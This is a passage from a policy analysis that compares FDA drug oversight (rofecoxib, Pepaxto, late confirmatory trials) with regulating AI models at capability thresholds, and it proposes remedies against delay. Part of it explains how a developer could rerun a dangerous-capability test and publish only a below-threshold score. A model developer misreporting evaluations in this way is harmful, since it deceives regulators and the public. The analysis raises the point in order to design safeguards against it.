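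### What AI Now thinks the FDA still offers

AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's approach suits general-purpose models poorly, because nobody can list all of their uses. It thinks the approach would work better for finished products with a definite purpose, and that rules for banks may be a better guide to the risks of the underlying models. The open-ended uses are a good reason not to certify a general-purpose model as safe, but they matter less for a capability threshold, because testers can look for one stated ability without knowing the model's other uses.

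The institute argues for learning from the FDA largely because of who has to produce the evidence. Drugmakers must supply it before they can sell a drug, whereas AI regulators have mostly acted after harm, often because a journalist or whistleblower had found the problem. People with small budgets then have to prove a large company wrong. If the developer has to supply the evidence, it has a reason to invest in better tests.

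AI Now also values the FDA as a source of public knowledge. Companies must give the agency extensive internal documentation, and it publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs. Outsiders can challenge a finding more easily when they can see how it was reached. Nissen and Wolski based their warning about rosiglitazone partly on trial results that its maker had posted online. A developer that publishes only "below threshold", without its prompts, tools and scores, gives outsiders very little to check. Documentation has limits, though. The FDA reviewed a full application for Tavneos without learning about the first analysis.

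The institute argues that regulators should ask AI companies for evidence of benefits as well as risks. The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks only because sponsors have to measure both. A regulator deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs the same information. In the example, temporary safeguards cost $5 million a month, but a real developer would probably know its own lost revenue much better than its users' losses. Without independent evidence of what the model does for hospitals or software companies, the regulator would have to take the developer's word for the cost of restricting it.

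## What companies gain from delay, in drugs and in AI

A company that overstates the burden of a restriction may delay it and earn more from sales in the meantime. Drug sponsors have often finished required studies late, and a few have fought withdrawals for months or years. Most of them probably believed in their drugs, but a company that makes millions of dollars from each month of delay can easily come to believe that the evidence needs another analysis.

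### When delay pays

A company gains from delay if:

*profit per month × months gained > expected penalty + added liability + lost reputation*

"Expected" means the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a one-in-five chance of a $1 billion fine counts as $200 million. Added liability includes only what the company will owe to people harmed during the delay, because it would owe money to the people harmed earlier in any case.

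By the time it withdrew rofecoxib, Merck was selling about $2.5 billion of the drug a year, or $208 million a month. It later paid out about $5.8 billion. Most of this, $4.85 billion, went to settle patients' lawsuits, according to *Merck Pleads Guilty, Pays $950 Million*. The rest went to the federal government and the states as a criminal fine of $321.6 million and a civil settlement of $628.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*.

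Merck pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor for promoting rofecoxib as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil settlement also covered allegedly misleading statements about the drug's heart safety. Neither the plea nor the settlement punished Merck for failing to run a heart trial, because no law had required one.

Merck kept selling the drug for 30 months after the label changed in April 2002, and earned about $6.25 billion in revenue, slightly more than it eventually paid. It gained less than that by waiting, because it had to make, distribute and advertise the pills. If it kept 60 cents of each dollar after these costs, which is only a guess, it gained $3.75 billion by waiting and lost about $2 billion overall. Merck could also have kept some of these sales by accepting a much stronger warning in 2002, so it gained even less by doing nothing.

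An executive in 2002 could have reached a different answer. With a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected cost was $2.9 billion, less than the profit. The payments were also years away. Discounted at 10% a year to April 2002, the 2007 and 2011 settlements were worth about $3.2 billion, and the profits from 30 more months of sales were worth $3.3 billion. Merck would also have owed part of the money to patients who had already taken the drug, whatever it did.

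Merck may never have made such a calculation, and its scientists had some evidence for the naproxen hypothesis. Still, the company stopped sales within days once APPROVe had removed most of the doubt. A company that keeps selling after a clear result is very likely to face consequences, while one that has not run the trial can point to real uncertainty. A sponsor therefore usually gains more by getting the evidence late than by resisting it.

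### Late studies and small fines

The US health department's inspector general estimated in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials, an average of about $21 million a month per drug. Trials for four drug applications were between five and nearly twelve years late.

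Some of the drugs may work, so not all of this money was necessarily wasted. Some of the spending also came before the trflagged deadlines had passed, because the inspector general counted trials that were overdue in May 2022. A study described by Medical Xpress (2022) gives a narrower figure. It found that traditional Medicare spent about $187 million in 2019 on seven drugs for 11 uses that lost their accelerated approval over the next two years.

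According to the same study, companies have little financial incentive to finish these trials, since they can already market their drugs fully. Insurers also pay full price before anyone has confirmed the benefit (AJMC, 2025). A sponsor whose drug works has some reason to finish, because ordinary approval removes the threat of a failed confirmatory trial. But a sponsor that suspects its drug does not work can expect the trial to end its sales.

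The FDA can fine sponsors that are late with ordered safety studies. FDA's *Notice to Industry* promises to "vigorously enforce" these requirements and warns that the agency may treat the drug as misbranded, which would make it illegal to sell. The inflation-adjusted maximum fine is $377,701 for one violation and $1,510,803 for all violations in one proceeding, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. Merck's rofecoxib sales matched the larger amount in a little over five hours. The FDA can add further fines if the sponsor still does not comply.

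Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* that by September 2017, ten years after Congress created these fines, the FDA had not imposed any for a late study. A search of warning letters since 2012 found only one about such a delay, sent to Merck. According to Citeline's *Merck's Postmarketing Study Delays Prompt FDA To Unsheathe New Enforcement Power*, the company's rodent safety studies of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet were 20 months behind schedule.

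The FDA told Mezher that it gives companies a chance to correct a problem before it acts. It calculated that 88% of post-marketing requirements were on schedule in 2015, and argued that scientific advances can make a study impractical or unnecessary. That is a fair defence of some delays. But a sponsor can avoid a fine by showing "good cause", and *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* points out that the FDA alone decides what counts as good cause.

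Fines may now be harder to impose. *Barn-Burned* (Dickos, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an FDA fine against a tobacco retailer because it violated the constitutional right to a jury trial. The government decided in August not to appeal. *The CMP Plot Thickens* (Dickos and Ellison, 2026) says this raises new questions about the FDA's fines outside tobacco. It adds that the government still seemed to be defending the tobacco fines in another court in September, so the matter is unsettled.

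Sponsors can also profit from the withdrawal process, since a drug normally stays on sale until the final order. A drug that earns $10 million a month would bring in $300 million during a proceeding as long as Makena's, and $75 million during one as long as Pepaxto's. Oncopeptides kept contesting the withdrawal of Pepaxto even though the drug was off the US market throughout, presumably because the company hoped to sell it again. A sponsor may therefore resist even when it has no current sales to protect.

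Pazdur, the FDA's cancer chief, told an industry audience that disputes like the one over Pepaxto take reviewers away from other companies' drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Fighting Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Hinders Other Sponsors' Applications, FDA's Pazdur Says* (2024). A sponsor deciding whether to fight a withdrawal has little reason to consider this effect on other companies.

### Why regulators may wait too

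Regulators have their own reasons to put off a correction and ask for more evidence. Patients who believe in a drug protest when the FDA withdraws it, as they did over Avastin and Makena, and the agency has to explain why it approved the drug. If it waits, most patients who take a useless drug never find out that it doesn't work. It is hard to tell how much these reasons slow the agency down. After the trial results came in, the FDA took between 13 and 26 months to propose each of the three contested withdrawals, and some of that time went to careful review.

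Officials face more pressure to hurry before approval than after it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency has deadlines for its reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why such deadlines can distort decisions. A missed deadline is easy to see, and Congress can quickly punish it by cutting the agency's funds, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

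Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found signs of this problem in 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14% of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved within two months of the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. FDA officials disputed the study that year. Only 21 drugs had been withdrawn or received a boxed warning, 14 of them approved close to the deadline, so small corrections to the data could change the result. If three of the 14 belonged in the other group, the ratio of the two rates would fall from 4.5 to 2.6.

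The 2012 study covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and found the same pattern. FDA decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers ran short of time for the last steps, such as settling the label and planning how to manage risks. This is plausible, but reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that worry them most. The deadlines may still have done more good than harm, because patients got effective drugs sooner.

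A deadline for testing AI models could have a similar effect. Under the June 2026 executive order, government testers can get up to 30 days with a model. If they see something odd on day 28, they can ask the developer to postpone the launch, which everyone involved will notice, or accept a risk that may never lead to harm.

Reluctance to reverse a decision seems less likely to delay the US government on AI than on drugs, because it does not formally approve models. The Commerce Department had no approval to defend when it acted against Fable 5. A developer that rules on its own model is in a worse position than the FDA, because correcting a mistake means both admitting it and losing money.

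### What AI developers know before anyone else

The FDA usually knows about drug trials. Carpenter and Ezell explain that sponsors must register experimental drugs with the agency, and that hospitals, universities and outside scientists take part in the trials. The regulator therefore learns the results at about the same time as the company. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. Developers have reasons to limit what they share, and they may not document some internal tests.

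The Tavneos case shows that a drug company can still hide an analysis, but an AI developer could hide one much more easily. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at a threshold, so that it has a 50% chance of scoring above the threshold on any one run. A developer that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. If it publishes only that score, outsiders will see an ordinary negative result. Nobody has to falsify anything, and the staff may believe that the higher scores came from a faulty setup.

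Government supervision as extensive as that of banks would make it harder for companies to delay. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. AI developers face nothing comparable. Even in the drug industry, close supervision before approval has not ensured that companies promptly complete the studies they commit to doing afterwards. One study they cite found that, after five years, sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments for drugs approved in 2008.

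AI models also have short commercial lives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Oncopeptides held off the withdrawal of Pepaxto for seven and a half months, and a developer that could delay reclassification for that long might have replaced the model by then. If a model earns most of its money in ten months, a four-month delay covers 40% of that time, compared with less than 3% for a drug with 12 years of protected sales.

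A developer usually has less to lose from reclassification than a drug's sponsor has from withdrawal. A reclassified model can often stay on sale with stricter safeguards, so the developer saves only the cost of those safeguards by waiting. If the safeguards would reduce the model's profit by 5%, delaying them for a month is worth a twentieth of what delaying a shutdown for a month would be worth.

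The EU's fines are also much larger than the FDA's. For a large provider, the maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover, which equals 11 days of sales. If half of the company's turnover comes from one model, the fine equals 22 days of that model's revenue. Safeguards that cost 5% of that revenue would take more than 14 months to cost as much as the fine. But if the company expects only a one-in-four chance of being fined, it would gain from any delay longer than about three and a half months.

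### Reasons to act early

Drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies earn more from new drugs than old ones, partly because of patents, so their profits depend on future approvals. The FDA may approve drugs faster for a company it trusts. AI developers release new models more often, so an approval system such as the one in the MONITOR Act would give them this incentive every few months.

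Current US rules give developers a weaker incentive to disclose problems and may even discourage disclosure. A developer that finds a problem in its own model could reasonably fear that telling the government would lead to a sudden, unexplained shutdown like Fable 5's. It would have less to fear if it knew in advance that an honest report would lead to temporary safeguards and a prompt second test.

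Liability gave Merck a much stronger reason to act than any fine for a late study. But nobody could tell which patients would have had heart attacks without the drug. Rofecoxib multiplied risk by 1.92 in the APPROVe trial, so it accounted for 48% of the heart attacks among the people taking it (0.92 ÷ 1.92). That is just below the 50% that plaintiffs must usually exceed in civil court to show that a drug "more likely than not" caused the harm.

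Victims of an attack planned with an AI model could have more trouble proving their case. They would have to find out which model the attacker used and show that it made a difference. Records could help, if the developer kept them. Liability also deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because it can't pay more than that. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers more reason to prevent moderate, traceable harms than to prevent a catastrophe.

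Customers can push a developer to report problems promptly or to delay. A bank that relies on a model wants its supplier to report problems promptly, but it also wants the model to keep working. Stricter safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, and some customers will move to a rival that blocks fewer, so a developer that corrects itself may gain trust and still lose sales.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, both companies took precautions before they were sure they were needed. Restrictions are probably harder to add later, once customers have built software around a model and the company has included the model's revenue in its forecasts.

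A sudden restriction also harms users. AJMC quotes a speaker who called it a "huge disruption" to take patients off a drug that turns out not to work. When Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5, its customers lost access within hours. This disruption can justify a phase-out like Canada's for Tavneos, but a company can also use it as an excuse for delay. To separate real need from excuse, a regulator could ask the developer to stop signing up new customers but keep supplying existing ones for a fixed period. This may still be too slow if the danger is severe.

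### Five ways to make delay less profitable

Suppose that shortly after a developer releases a model, an internal test suggests the model is above a threshold that requires stricter safeguards. The safeguards would cost $5 million a month, and the developer expects to replace the model in 12 months, so doing nothing would save it $60 million. It estimates a 25% chance that someone will discover what it knew, which would cost it $100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $25 million, so the developer can expect to gain $35 million by waiting.

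The table shows how five remedies would change this invented example if a repeat test found the ability and the developer then had to add the safeguards.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Cost avoided by waiting | Expected penalty | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $60 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| Retest date fixed before release | Retest after 3 months | $15 million | $25 million | −$10 million |
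| Disclosure of every test run | Chance of discovery rises to 70% | $60 million | $70 million | −$10 million |
| Independent testers | Chance of discovery rises to 50% | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Provisional restrictions | An outsider challenges the finding after 2 months | $10 million | $25 million | −$15 million |
| Status that lapses | Finding expires after 6 months | $30 million | $25 million | $5 million |

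A developer can agree to a fixed retest date more easily before release, when it doesn't yet know the result and has no sales to protect. According to Pink Sheet, Pazdur has observed that the longest delays were for drugs whose confirmatory trials were not under way at approval. A date alone will not produce a good test, so the agreement would also have to set a minimum testing effort and triggers for an earlier test. The regulator would also need to attach an automatic consequence to a missed date, since the FDA's threat of fines has not kept drug studies on time.

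A record of every test run would expose an AI developer that ran a test five times and published only the best-looking result. Drug law already requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on a public website. Sponsors that don't can be fined up to $15,107, plus up to the same amount for each day the omission remains uncorrected after a notice period, according to eCFR. Even so, the FDA found in April 2026 that about 30% of the trials very likely to fall under this requirement had no results on the website. It sent letters to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, according to Hawaii Medical Journal's *FDA Pushes Clinical Trial Transparency in 2026* (2026).

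A drug trial takes months and involves many people, while an engineer can run a small AI test in an afternoon. A developer may run thousands of these tests, including many that fail because of software bugs. Publishing them all would bury the important results and could teach attackers which methods work. A more practical rule would require the developer to log every run automatically, publish the number of runs and the range of scores, and let a regulator inspect the rest.

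Disclosure rules can also discourage developers from looking for bad news. If an optional test has a 10% chance of revealing an ability that would require $60 million in safeguards, running it costs the developer an expected $6 million, plus the cost of the test itself. A developer that never runs the test has nothing to disclose, so a disclosure rule has to come with a minimum amount of testing, including some by outside testers.

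Independent testers do not lose sales when they find a dangerous ability. A regulator could assign them and collect their fees from developers, so that developers can't pick lenient ones. But outside testers may know a model less well than its developers do, and so fail to bring out its full ability. They also need access to the weights or to versions without safeguards, which creates another opportunity for theft. A tester who wants publicity may also be too quick to announce a danger, so another team should have to reproduce an alarming result before it leads to lasting restrictions.

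**Provisional restrictions.** Once a credible challenge triggers temporary safeguards, the developer wants a quick decision, whereas a drug sponsor profits from every month before the final order. The main drawback is false alarms. In the earlier example, 45 of the 81 models that failed a second test were below the threshold. If safeguards cost $5 million a month per model, the developers and users of those 45 would spend $225 million a month on unnecessary safeguards. A rival might also raise a weak challenge to slow a competitor.

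The regulator also has less reason to hurry once restrictions are in place. The FDA kept its restrictions on rosiglitazone for three years while experts re-examined the evidence, and by then most doctors had switched to other drugs. A provisional restriction on an AI model should therefore expire after a month or two unless the regulator can show that further testing supports it. A developer could try to withhold access to the model until the restriction expires, so any delay it causes should extend the restriction.

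One proposal, from the study described by Medical Xpress, is to limit how long companies can market drugs with accelerated approval before confirming their benefit. A finding that an AI model is below the threshold could expire in the same way, with temporary safeguards taking effect unless new tests support the finding. The developer would then have to produce evidence to avoid the cost of the safeguards, instead of waiting for someone else to produce it. In the table, a six-month limit is too long to remove the gain from delay, but adding independent testers would turn a $5 million gain into a $20 million loss.

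For drugs, a strict time limit could take an effective treatment away from patients because a trial in a rare disease recruited slowly. A shortage of qualified testers could likewise take a useful AI model away from its users, and an overworked regulator might renew every finding without looking closely. Developers could also release a slightly changed model every five months to get a new expiry date, unless the new version had to keep the old one. Expiry would do little about published weights, because nobody can recall them.

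Each of these remedies works better if developers have a reason to report their own mistakes. Regulators often reduce fines for companies that come forward, but that would not be enough in the example. The developer would still have to pay $60 million for safeguards if it reported the problem, compared with an expected penalty of $25 million if it kept quiet. For reporting to be cheaper, the penalty for hiding the result would have to exceed $240 million if the chance of discovery were 25%, or about $86 million if it were 70%.
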